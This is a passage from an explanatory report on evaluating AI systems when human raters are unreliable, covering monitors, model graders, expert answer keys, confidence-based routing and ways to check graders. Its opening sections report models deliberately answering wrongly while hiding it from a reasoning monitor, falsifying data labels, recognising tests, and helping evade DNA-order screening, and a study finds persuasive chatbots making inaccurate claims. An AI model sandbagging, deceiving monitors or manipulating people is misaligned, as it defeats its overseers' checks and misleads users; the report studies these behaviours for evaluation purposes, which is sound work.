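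People could not realistically read all of the more than 108,000 continuations, but they could read the 107 that the monitor flagged. This would be worthwhile because even a tiny false alarm rate matters when real cases are this rare. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.03% of tasks, it would produce about 16 false flags for each model, nearly half of Astra's total. Equal numbers of false flags would make Astra's relative improvement look smaller than it was. If the monitor made more errors on one model's style than on the other's, it could bias the comparison in either direction.

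A monitor also needs the right evidence. Many monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and Astra can control what it writes there. OpenAI told Astra and Sol to get questions wrong on purpose and hide it. A monitor that saw only the reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors but nearly all of Sol's. An annotator reading the same text would probably have had trouble catching Astra's errors too.

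Showing the monitor the model's actions helps when misbehavior leaves a trace. OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy server, and a monitor that saw both reasoning and actions caught every successful attack. Deliberately wrong answers to multiple-choice questions leave no such trace, and the first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system caught almost none of them.

Some safety evaluations can be scored without interpretation. In a sabotage test, OpenAI simulated its own internal services and had a program inspect their state to check whether the model had succeeded. In another test with a countable outcome, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. However, in Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at one high effort setting and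 51% at maximum effort. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about how well aligned the model is.

When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it reported an "automated alignment assessment" covering deception and cooperation with misuse, among other behaviors. The label makes clear that a program did the scoring. Anthropic rated Mythos 5's overall level of misaligned behavior as low and similar to that of the earlier Opus 4.8, but readers would need the separate results for deception to know whether it had stayed the same.

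### Specialist biological and chemical answers

Few annotators have the laboratory experience to judge whether a suggested fix for a failed virology experiment would work, so developers instead have experts write the questions and answers in advance. For multiple-choice questions, a program then only has to compare the model's choice with the answer key. The score still depends on the experts' judgment.

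The GPT-6 Astra card has four tests of this kind. OpenAI prioritizes biology and uses the biological tests to decide the risk level for biology and chemistry together, so the tests don't give separate scores for chemical answers. The expert threshold below is about the 80th-percentile expert score, except in the tacit-knowledge test, where it is the score of the experts' most common answers.

| Test | Questions | Expert threshold | Astra, raw score | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
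|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

A response gets credit on the virology test only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Thirty-six virology experts averaged 22.1%, so a panel of virologists without the answer key would probably make many mistakes marking the model's answers. The two protocol tests require short written answers, and OpenAI does not say in those passages whether a person or a model checks them against the expert's answers.

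Astra refuses some hazardous questions, and OpenAI counts those refusals as correct to avoid underestimating what the model knows. On the tacit-knowledge test, this raises Astra's score by 26.7 percentage points, or 16 of the 60 questions, moving it from well below the threshold to well above it. Leaving those questions out would give 38 correct answers out of 44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold. OpenAI uses probes to identify the refusals, so an automated component affects the result even when experts wrote the answer key.

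SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risk, leaves refusals out of its benchmark scores. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version of the model scored about 61% on the virology test. SecureBio says this score reflects performance on the questions the model answered, not the help a user would get with the safeguards on.

Refusal can also be a separate dimension. SecureBio tested whether an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra would help someone evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. With the separate biological classifiers turned off, the model refused only 2.1% of requests. In some of the other cases, it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. A scorer that looked only for harmful sequences might pass such an answer, even though the method could still work on a dangerous sequence. OpenAI later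 supplied an updated version that refused every request.

SecureBio's virologists also questioned the model to test what it knew and whether it would answer high-risk questions. SecureBio lists these manual assessments separately from the benchmarks, so readers can tell which evidence came from experts examining the model's answers and which came from comparing a benchmark score with an expert baseline.

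None of these scores directly measures how much a novice could accomplish with the model's help. An uplift study tests this by comparing how well participants with and without access to an AI system perform a task. As a precaution, OpenAI treats GPT-6 Astra as having high biological capability, and says further laboratory uplift studies may change that conclusion.

### Manipulation and persuasion

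People may not know what changed their minds, so asking them whether a chatbot manipulated them is unreliable. An evaluator can instead measure their opinions before and after a conversation and compare the change with that in a control group. But a change of opinion does not prove manipulation, because a model can also persuade people with relevant and accurate facts. The evaluator also needs to know whether the model's claims were true, and the participants are poor judges of that.

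*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Those in the treatment groups talked for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after. The persuasive effect was the difference in average final opinion between people who had a persuasive conversation and a control group who did not. For GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later.

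A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of the 466,769 checkable claims in the conversations, each on a scale from 0 to 100. Claims that scored above 50 counted as accurate, and 81% of them met that threshold. On a subset of claims, the model's ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Hackenburg and colleagues name the grader and keep its results separate from the persuasion measure instead of combining them into a hybrid total.

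Participants could hardly have checked the model's claims in place of the grader. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer of two versions of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation on average. In a nine-minute conversation, a participant would have about 20 seconds to check each claim while also reading and replying.

The instruction to use facts and evidence was the most persuasive of the eight strategies tested. It moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. It also made the most persuasive models less accurate. In the newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with this instruction, compared with 78% with the others.

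The same pattern appeared between the two versions of GPT-4o, which Hackenburg and colleagues treat as equal in size and different only in their later training. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.53 percentage points lower.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained open models to persuade. In reward modeling, a second model predicted which of at least twelve candidate replies would be most persuasive, and the chatbot sent that one. In supervised fine-tuning, the chatbot learned to imitate persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The last column below, which is not from the study, shows how a total that weighted persuasion and accuracy equally would change.

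| Change | Persuasion | Accurate claims | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o instead of older | +3.50 | −12.53 | −4.52 |
| Reward modeling | +2.32 | −2.22 | +0.05 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +0.26 | +4.89 | +2.58 |

Reward modeling made the chatbots more persuasive and less accurate, but the average of the two scores hardly changes. For the newer GPT-4o the average falls, which doesn't show that the model became more persuasive. Which version of GPT-4o scores higher also depends on the weights. If persuasion has weight *w* and accuracy 1 − *w*, the two versions tie when 3.50*w* = 12.53(1 − *w*), or at about *w* = 0.78. The newer version scores higher only if persuasion has more weight than that.

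Persuasion counts as desirable in this total, as it might for a campaign. A safety evaluator would more likely count it as a risk and reverse its sign. Both components would then get worse for the newer GPT-4o, and the total would fall by 8.02 points. But a reader couldn't tell from the total whether the model had become more persuasive, less accurate or both, and those problems may need different remedies.

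With the separate figures, Hackenburg and colleagues could also test whether false claims made the models persuasive. Telling one model to use fabricated information raised its share of inaccurate claims by 2.51 points but did not significantly change its persuasiveness. Across all conditions, the researchers found no evidence that more inaccurate claims went with more persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims. The models seem to have been persuasive because they offered a lot of information, with more errors as a side effect.

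The errors can still be harmful. In the combination of conditions estimated to be most persuasive, the chatbots made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% (roughly 6.6 claims) were inaccurate. Across the study, they averaged 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16.0% (roughly 0.9 claims) were inaccurate.

The persuasion results come from randomized comparisons between people, but the accuracy results depend on the grader being equally accurate in every condition. The correlation of 0.84 supports the grader's overall accuracy but does not show that it is the same across conditions. A model that makes more claims may include more obscure ones, and if the grader tends to mark obscure but true claims as inaccurate, it would overstate the loss of accuracy. The grader was also a version of GPT-4o, so it could have shared some factual errors with the GPT-4o models it was checking.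 Grading errors are unlikely to explain all of the 12.53-point gap, but the 2.22-point gap from reward modeling is small enough that they could matter.

The table below draws on the evaluations in this section. Where OpenAI does not name a scorer, the entry says so.

| Dimension | Why people struggle | Usual scorer | Usual check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | They must find a source for every claim | Model grader with web search, where named | People rate some of the same claims |
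| Breach of content policy | They must know detailed rules and read long conversations | Model grader applying the policy | Staff read outputs when a result is surprising |
| Sycophancy | One answer does not show what the model would tell someone who disagrees | Unnamed, probably automated | Comparison with a sample of real responses |
| Deception about the model's own actions | The final message does not show what the model did | Automated monitor, a program that inspects the outcome, or unnamed | Planted obstacles and examination of flagged cases |
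| Specialist biological or chemical answers | Few people have the laboratory experience | Answer key, with the scorer of written answers often unnamed | Experts review the questions and take the same test |
| Manipulation | They may not know what changed their minds or whether the claims were true | Change in participants' opinions, plus a model grader for accuracy | Control group for persuasion, and fact-checkers for a subset of claims |

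## Choosing between experts, assisted raters, automated scores and no score

When a pilot shows that annotators misjudge a dimension, the evaluator has five choices. The table matches each choice to the causes of failure described earlier.

| Choice | Main cost | What it needs | Cause of failure it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire experts | High pay per item | Trained people with enough time | Lack of knowledge |
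| Give annotators evidence | Slower ratings and a search tool | Sources that settle the question | Missing evidence, or too little time to find it |
| Send only some items to people | Human ratings for a fraction of the items | A signal of where the automated scorer is likely to be wrong, and trusted labels to test that signal | Any cause that leaves people worse on average but better on some items |
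| Automate the whole dimension | Little per item, but more for checking | Evidence that the scorer is accurate | Too little time, or misleading style, when the answer can be checked |
| Leave the dimension blank | The missing information | A clear notice to readers | A criterion that nobody can apply consistently |

Evaluators can combine these choices, for example by sending the hardest items to experts and giving those experts evidence.

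### What the choices cost

Automated scoring is not always much cheaper than crowdwork. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which compares ways of labeling opinions in text, three crowdworker ratings of one example cost about £0.41. Estimated model costs per label ranged from at most $0.0025 for a self-hosted model to about $0.36 for GPT-5.2 Pro.

Experts cost far more. *JudgmentBench* (2026) had 51 lawyers assess legal work and encouraged them to spend no more than 20 minutes on each evaluation. Their time was worth about $48,500, at hourly rates of $125 or $1,000 depending on where the lawyers came from. That is roughly $16 for each of the dataset's 1,539 scores and 1,530 comparisons. Experts are worth the cost when annotators lack knowledge, but they can also run out of time, as the specialists in the *DeepFact* study did.

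For long outputs, checking the grader can take much more work than running it. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of AI research agents, used a model grader for 2,304 report evaluations at $0.27 each, or $629 in total. To check graders against people, ten PhD-level annotators judged 3,695 pairs of a report and a scoring criterion, drawn from only 12 reports. Two people labeled each pair and a third settled disagreements, so the check took more than 7,000 human labels.

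Leaving a dimension blank takes no work, but readers may overlook the gap. The forum post *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* describes a case in which Apollo Research could not get meaningful results because the model was too aware of being tested. The post argues that this finding was alarming and that the published account buried it as a procedural footnote. A blank is more useful if the evaluator puts it where the score would have been and gives the reason.

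### People and an AI rater on the same facts

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether people can improve on an AI rater that is more accurate than they are. They took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters trained in fact-checking labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict served as the trusted label.

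The annotators came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, and could search the web. The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained to look for evidence online. Jain and colleagues then tried confidence-based routing, which keeps the AI's rating when its confidence is high and has people rate the remaining items.

| Who judged the sentences | Correct |
|---|---|
| Single annotators | 75.1% |
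| Majority vote of the annotators | 80.6% |
| AI rater | 87.7% |
| AI rater, with annotators judging the 280 sentences on which its confidence was 0.62 or less | 89.3% |
| The same, with the annotators also seeing search results and evidence | 91.3% |

An appendix to the study gives an overall figure of 84.7% for the annotators' majority vote, which is still below the AI rater. But on the 280 low-confidence sentences, the annotators' majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI rater 60.5%. An evaluator who looked only at the overall figures would miss this difference and replace the annotators.

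### How the routing worked

Jain and colleagues ran the AI rater 50 times on each sentence instead of asking it how confident it was. In each run, the rater split the sentence into factual claims, searched the web, selected quotations, judged each claim, and rated the sentence accurate only if every claim was. A program then discarded the runs that broke the required format, leaving an average of 33.25 runs per sentence.

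The most common verdict among the remaining runs became the AI's rating, and the share of runs that gave this verdict was its confidence. Since there were only two possible verdicts, confidence could range from 0.5 to 1. For example, if 20 of 33 runs called a sentence accurate, confidence was 0.61 and the sentence went to people, but with 21 runs it was 0.64 and the AI's rating was kept.

The gain over the AI alone equals the share of items sent to people times the difference between human and AI accuracy on those items. Here people received 14.6% of the sentences and were 10.8 percentage points more accurate than the AI on them, so the gain was about 1.6 points.

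This gain depends on the AI's confidence being related to its accuracy. If the two were unrelated, the 280 sentences would be like a random sample, on which people would be about 80.6% accurate and the AI 87.7%. Sending those sentences to people would then lower overall accuracy by about 1 point.

Jain and colleagues stress calibration, which means that ratings given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Deciding which sentences to send to people also requires the rater to be less confident on the ones it gets wrong. A rater that was right on 87.7% of sentences and reported 87.7% confidence on every one would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help identify which sentences people should check.

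The gain also requires people and the AI to make partly independent errors. The AI's accuracy was about 92% on the sentences it kept and 60.5% on those it gave up. The annotators' accuracy dropped much less, from roughly 82% to 71.3%. If it had dropped as much as the AI's, there would have been no gain.

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 on the same sentences they used to measure the result, so 89.3% may be slightly optimistic. However, a range of thresholds gave better results than the AI alone, so the gain does not depend on that exact value. A more serious limit is that more than half of the AI's errors never reached a person. Its accuracy figures imply about 236 errors, of which around 125 had confidence above the threshold.

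### Why the AI's verdict misled people

Jain and colleagues next tested nine kinds of AI help, each with a separate group of annotators, and compared them with a tenth group that had no help. The table shows averages for single annotators in three of the ten groups on the 280 low-confidence sentences. The "about 45%" follows from the other two figures in its row and is not from the study.

| What annotators saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
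|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotations, the AI's reasoning and its verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The last row shows over-reliance, which means following the AI when it is wrong and doing worse than without help. Showing the verdict with the AI's reasoning helped people when the AI was right and harmed them when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly canceled out. Showing the verdict with only a confidence figure also caused over-reliance. When people saw the verdict alone, the decline in their performance when the AI was wrong was too small to rule out chance.

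Routing makes this problem worse because it sends people the sentences the AI judges least reliably. The AI was wrong on nearly 40% of the 280 sentences, so its verdict was often bad advice. The quotations were copied word for word from websites, and a person could still use them to reach the right answer when the AI was wrong.

Annotators still relied too much on the assistant even though Jain and colleagues told them it could make mistakes and labeled its verdicts as possibly incorrect. Offering some annotators a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy did not reduce over-reliance either.

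Search results with quotations were the only kind of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. Because nine kinds were tested, this result could be partly luck (*p* = 0.023). Other studies also find that AI suggestions help mostly when they are right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people a model's two most likely answers with brief explanations. Human accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly, but the 5.3-point rise on the others was not statistically significant.

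In a larger follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) showed people three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, in random order and without the model's confidence. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, the accuracy of the human majority was lower with this help (20.6%) than without it (36.7%). The researchers did not establish that they had assigned people to the conditions at random, so some of the difference may come from who took part.

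An evaluator who wants to show annotators the AI's opinion can at least collect each annotator's own judgment first, as *WhoSaidIt* (2026) did when labeling what texts reveal about their writers. Showing the label from the start may not save time, since *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) cites evidence that seeing a model's labels makes annotators more confident but no faster. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers drifted toward a model's suggestions. Experts may be more willing to overrule a model, but the paper leaves that question open.

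Over-reliance also weakens any later check of a model grader. Annotators who have seen a model's verdict will agree with it more often, even when it is wrong, so their ratings are no longer independent evidence of the model's accuracy.

### How practice changed the result

The help became less useful as the annotators gained experience. In a later round with the same pool of people, single annotators without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. When low-confidence sentences were routed to the annotators' majority vote, accuracy was 90.3% without help, 90.5% with search results and quotations, and 88.9% when annotators saw everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence.

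Seeing everything made little overall difference to less practiced annotators, but on the 280 low-confidence sentences it lowered their individual accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

The annotators who scored 91.3% could have taken part in the earlier rounds, while those who scored 89.3% were new to the task. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have raised the 91.3% figure. The comparison between separate groups, in which accuracy rose from 67.3% to 73.3%, is better evidence that the quotations themselves helped.

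An evaluator should therefore test any assistance on annotators who have as much practice as those in the real evaluation, and repeat the test if the work continues for months. Training the annotators may help as much as building a tool for them.

### What full automation gives up

A hybrid score that automates a whole dimension uses the grader even for items that people rate more accurately. In Jain and colleagues' data, full automation would have produced about 30 more wrong ratings than routing some sentences to unassisted annotators. Those errors amount to only 1.6% of the sentences, and an evaluator might accept them if the systems being tested differ greatly.

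The loss matters more if the affected items are important or unevenly spread across the systems being compared. For a health chatbot, the grader might be least certain about unusual drug combinations, where a mistake could do the most harm. If one chatbot discusses such combinations more often than another, the grader's errors will also distort the comparison between them.

Having people rate only the uncertain items can be fairly cheap. Jain and colleagues' annotators made about 25 ratings an hour on the full set without help, and about 15 an hour on harder sentences when given evidence. At those speeds, five ratings per sentence would take around 380 hours for all 1,918 sentences and around 95 hours for the 280 uncertain ones. At $15 an hour, the rate Shi, Christ and colleagues paid, the cost would fall from about $5,700 to $1,400. *Double Triangle Annotation* cites earlier work that cut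 annotation costs by 50–96% in this way.

### When routing fails

Routing has worked less well on other tasks. Xu and colleagues tested it on questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of the test questions and the human majority on 49.9%. Routing reached 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance in this study. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. On the deception tasks, the model's confidence predicted whether its answers were right no better than chance.

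Shi, Christ and colleagues found more room for improvement using 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Sonnet was right on 65.3%, and people were right on another 12.7% that Sonnet missed, so a perfect router would have reached 78.0%. This gain is probably larger than usual because the researchers chose tasks that are hard for models.

A router raises accuracy when it replaces a wrong AI answer with a right human one, and lowers it when it does the reverse. Shi, Christ and colleagues tested routers on 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human–AI pairing, and the routers achieved almost none of the possible gain. Even when the researchers picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of people and AI alone.

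Routing worked better on factual questions that people could answer by searching the web, where it raised Sonnet's accuracy from 81.2% to about 86%. It barely helped Gemini 3 Flash, which was already at 89.2%. But on three datasets about unsafe or deceptive behavior, three routing methods all missed about 59% of the cases in which people could have corrected the AI. Routing is therefore more promising for judging factual accuracy than for judging deception.

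A grader can also be wrong on most of the labels it is confident about. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested Jev, a model that gives a label with a confidence score. On an empathy task, Jev's confidence was at least 0.9 on 78% of the items, but only 38.3% of those labels were right. A router that kept labels with a confidence of at least 0.9 would have kept all of them, including the wrong ones.

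The evaluator therefore needs trusted labels to check whether confidence predicts accuracy on the dimension in question. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which sends uncertain items to a stronger model, sets its threshold on labeled items from the target task. Relying on stated confidence without this check can fail. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026), researchers aimed for 85% agreement with people and kept GPT-4's judgments when its stated confidence was at least 85%. On two of the four datasets, no run met the target.

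This is a serious objection to routing here, because annotators who failed the pilot cannot supply those labels. *Metric Match* (2026) points out that model graders in general face the same circularity, since measuring whether a grader can replace costly human labels requires such labels.

An evaluator needs more than a handful of labels. On Jain and colleagues' 280 low-confidence sentences, the 10.8-point difference between people and the AI had a standard error of about 4 points, assuming their errors were independent. With only 50 such sentences, the standard error would have been about 9 points, too large to tell whether people were better. The evaluator also needs labels for high-confidence items to know how many errors the router leaves in place.

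Agreement between different models is another possible signal, and the evaluator can compute it without labels. *Double Triangle Annotation* uses it in place of a single model's confidence. But models tend to make the same mistakes. In Shi, Christ and colleagues' data, the correlation between Sonnet's and Gemini's correctness was 0.60, compared with 0.41 for pairs of a model and a human majority. Disagreement between models can help select items for people to review, but it will miss errors the models share.

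### The choice for the health chatbots

The evaluator of chatbots A and B could first try the cheapest fix, showing the annotators relevant passages from medical guidelines without the grader's verdict. If they still miss planted errors that doctors catch, the evaluator needs doctors to judge at least some of the answers. In the Google DeepMind study, annotators had an advantage on low-confidence sentences about general facts, but laypeople may have no such advantage on drug interactions.

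Suppose each chatbot gives 100 answers, and a doctor takes 20 minutes to rate each one at $125 an hour. Having one doctor rate all 200 would cost about $8,300. If the grader has low confidence in its scores for 15% of the answers, sending only those 30 to a doctor would cost $1,250. Adding 30 randomly chosen answers with high-confidence scores would double that cost, but without them this design cannot reveal mistakes in the high-confidence scores.

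The evaluator should apply the same threshold to both chatbots and check how many of each chatbot's answers go to the doctor. If the doctor is stricter than the grader and sees more of A's answers, A will lose points because of who rated its answers.

| What the pilot shows about factual accuracy | Choice | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators catch most planted errors once they can see the guidelines | Give annotators evidence | Shows them the passages but not the grader's verdict |
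| Doctors catch errors that annotators miss even with the guidelines, and the grader misses them too | Hire experts | Pays doctors to rate accuracy for both chatbots |
| The grader is better overall, but doctors are better where it is unsure | Send some items to people | Sends doctors the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the others |
| The grader is at least as accurate as the available people at every level of confidence | Automate the whole dimension | Reports the grader's scores of 76 and 90 separately from the human scores |
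| Nobody catches the errors reliably, or there are no trusted labels to test this | Leave the dimension blank | Reports 81.67 and 80.33 as averages for clarity, helpfulness and tone, and states beside them that factual accuracy has no score |

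## Checking an automated scorer without a reliable human standard

Evaluators usually compare an automated scorer with people on a sample of outputs and, if the two agree, trust the scorer on the rest. This works poorly for a hybrid score, where the evaluator automated a dimension because people judge it badly. An annotator may be wrong about a drug interaction, for example, whether or not a model grader agrees.

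### What 75% agreement can establish

OpenAI checked its factuality grader for GPT-5 by having people independently judge claims that the grader had extracted from answers. They agreed with the grader on 75% of the claims. OpenAI also inspected the disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more factual errors than the people did, which gave the company confidence in the grader.

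Suppose the people were right on 80% of the claims. OpenAI gives no such figure, but the annotators' majority vote in the Google DeepMind study was right about that often. Let *x* be the share of claims that both the people and the grader got wrong. The people were wrong on 0.20 of the claims, so they alone were wrong on 0.20 − *x*. Because there are only two possible verdicts, the people and the grader disagree exactly when one is wrong and the other is right. They disagreed on 0.25 of the claims, so the grader alone was wrong on 0.25 − (0.20 − *x*), or 0.05 + *x*. Adding the shared errors gives the grader a total error rate of 0.05 + 2*x*.

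Since *x* can range from 0 to 0.20, the grader's accuracy can range from 95% down to 55%. If the errors were independent, *x* would equal 0.20 × (0.05 + 2*x*), so *x* would be about 0.017 and the accuracy about 92%.

| Claims both got wrong (*x*) | Grader's accuracy | Disagreements in which the grader was right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 80% |
| 1.7% (independent errors) | 92% | 73% |
| 5% | 85% | 60% |
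| 7.5% | 80% | 50% |
| 10% | 75% | 40% |
| 20% | 55% | 0% |

The last column shows what the manual inspection adds. If the grader was right in most of the disagreements, it was more accurate than the people, and under the 80% assumption its accuracy was between 80% and 95%. Inspecting disagreements can show which side is more accurate, but it can't reveal the errors they share. If both sides had been wrong on the same 30% of the claims and the grader had been right in four-fifths of the disagreements, the grader would have been right on only 65% of the claims and the people on 50%.

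Agreement can be evidence of shared errors. If the annotators were right on only 70% of the claims, a perfect grader would agree with them on 70%. If a grader agreed with them on 75%, both would be wrong on at least 5% of the claims.

OpenAI also does not report the share of disagreements that the grader won, whether the inspectors knew which verdict was the grader's, or how many claims each side marked as false. If each side had marked 15% of the claims as false at random, they would have agreed 74.5% of the time.

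The people also checked only the claims that the grader had extracted. Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, four of them false, and the grader skips three of the false ones and one true one. Even if it judges the remaining 16 perfectly, it will report an error rate of about 6% instead of 20%. People who see only those 16 claims will agree with every verdict. To catch missed claims, the evaluator could have people list the claims in a few answers themselves and compare their lists with the grader's.

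### Five checks and what they miss

An evaluator has several ways to check a scorer without relying on ordinary annotators, and none is enough alone.

| Check | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on a random sample | How often the scorer is right on real outputs | Rare errors, and errors that experts also miss |
| Planted errors | How many known errors the scorer catches | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |
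| Outside records | Whether the scorer matches an established answer | Claims that no record covers, and mistakes in the records |
| A second scorer from another model family | Errors peculiar to one model | Errors that models share |
| Inspection of disagreements | Which of two raters is more accurate | Every case that both get wrong |

Expert labels are the most direct check, provided that the experts have time and sources and do not see the scorer's verdict. They also take many hours to produce. In *Beyond Consensus*, a study of AI feedback on students' programs, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) needed an estimated 200 person-hours to label the output of five models on 366 programs. Another design requires less expert time: less expert annotators label most of the items and are tested on a small expert set. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had a more experienced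 team label 210 items and found that their regular annotators matched those labels 91% of the time on average. With either design, a random sample provides little evidence about rare failures. If one answer in 100 recommends a dangerous dose, a sample of 200 will contain about two.

When real errors are rare, an evaluator can plant as many as the test needs. But a scorer's average catch rate on planted errors depends on the mix of error types. If a scorer catches 95% of wrong doses and 40% of missing warnings, it will catch 67.5% of a planted set split evenly between the two. If nine in ten real errors are missing warnings and the rest are wrong doses, it will catch only 45.5% of real errors.

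The evaluator can also measure shared errors directly by giving the same planted errors to annotators and counting how many both they and the scorer miss. In the first round of the *DeepFact* study, the AI agent and the specialists shared 16 errors, about as many as the 15 expected if their errors were independent. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't carry over to other tasks. If the errors in OpenAI's check had been as correlated as those of models and people in the study by Shi, Christ and colleagues (0.41), the grader's accuracy would have been about 66%. The grader would also have been right in only about a fifth of the disagreements, which does not fit what OpenAI's inspection found.

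Outside records, such as drug labels or reference answers, don't depend on the annotators in the evaluation, but they contain mistakes too. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) had crowdworkers check the reference answers in a well-known question-answering dataset, and the workers judged only 73.5% of them correct. The researchers looked at 30 of the rejected answers and found that about 95% were wrong. One reference answer said that a pregnant woman can first feel the fetus move at 37 to 41 weeks, which is around the time of birth. Two systems gave the same wrong answer, and an automatic metric that counts matching words gave them a perfect score.

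Inspecting disagreements takes the least work of these checks and is the easiest to misuse. When a new medical test and an imperfect reference disagree about a patient, researchers run another test to settle the matter. Using the results to score the new test is called discrepancy analysis. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review of ways to evaluate tests without a gold standard, warns that this produces biased estimates. The earlier arithmetic shows why. If OpenAI had counted every agreement as correct and settled only the disagreements, it would have measured the grader's error rate as 0.05 + *x* instead of 0.05 + 2*x*. The error always favors the grader, because rechecking only the disagreements can raise its score but never lower it.

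Inspection is still worth doing if the evaluator keeps it separate from the score. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* does this for a joint infection test. The researchers investigated the samples on which their test and the comparison method disagreed and published the findings, but did not use them to recalculate the test's performance.

The bias goes away if an expert also examines a random sample of the agreements. If an expert had checked 100 of the claims on which OpenAI's grader and the people agreed, and found both wrong on four, *x* would be about 0.03. If the people were right on 80% of all claims, the grader's accuracy would then be about 89%, with a standard error of roughly 3 points. The plausible range would be far narrower than 55% to 95%.

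### Why a second model adds less than it seems

With three raters, an evaluator can try to calculate each rater's accuracy from agreement alone. If errors are independent and each rater is equally accurate on true and false claims, raters 1 and 2, with accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂, will agree with probability (1 + (2*a*₁ − 1)(2*a*₂ − 1)) / 2. The three pairs of raters give three such equations with three unknown accuracies. For example, if two graders each agree with people on 75% of claims and with each other on 90%, solving the equations gives an accuracy of about 95% for each grader and about 78% for the people.

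But the same figures also fit two graders that are right only 85% of the time. The calculation would overestimate their accuracy because shared errors increase agreement. If each grader is wrong on 15% of the claims and they share two-thirds of those errors, they will still agree on 90% of the claims. If people are right on 80% of the claims, and each grader is wrong together with them on 5%, each grader will still agree with people on 75%.

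Models share many errors, even when different companies built them. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, two model graders shared about two-thirds of their errors. If each grader is wrong on 10% of items and they share errors at that rate, about 7% of the verdicts they agree on will be wrong, compared with about 1% if their errors were independent.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much correlated errors reduce the benefit of a larger panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, and the majority answer of 100 human annotators was treated as correct. If *k* graders' errors have an average correlation of *φ*, the panel is equivalent to about *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) independent votes. Nine graders with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 votes,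 and adding graders without limit at that correlation would raise this only to about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time.

Some of this overlap arises because certain items are hard for everyone. Kohli grouped the items by how much the human annotators disagreed and found that difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that all 32 of its graders disagreed with the human label on 38 items in one dataset, 8 in another and 4 in a third, but cautions that differences in difficulty can also produce such clusters.

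Newer graders with different designs still share errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared Jev, a labeling model that writes no reasoning, with graders from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, expecting such different designs to make different errors. When Jev was confident and wrong, the other graders gave the same answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies also made those errors.

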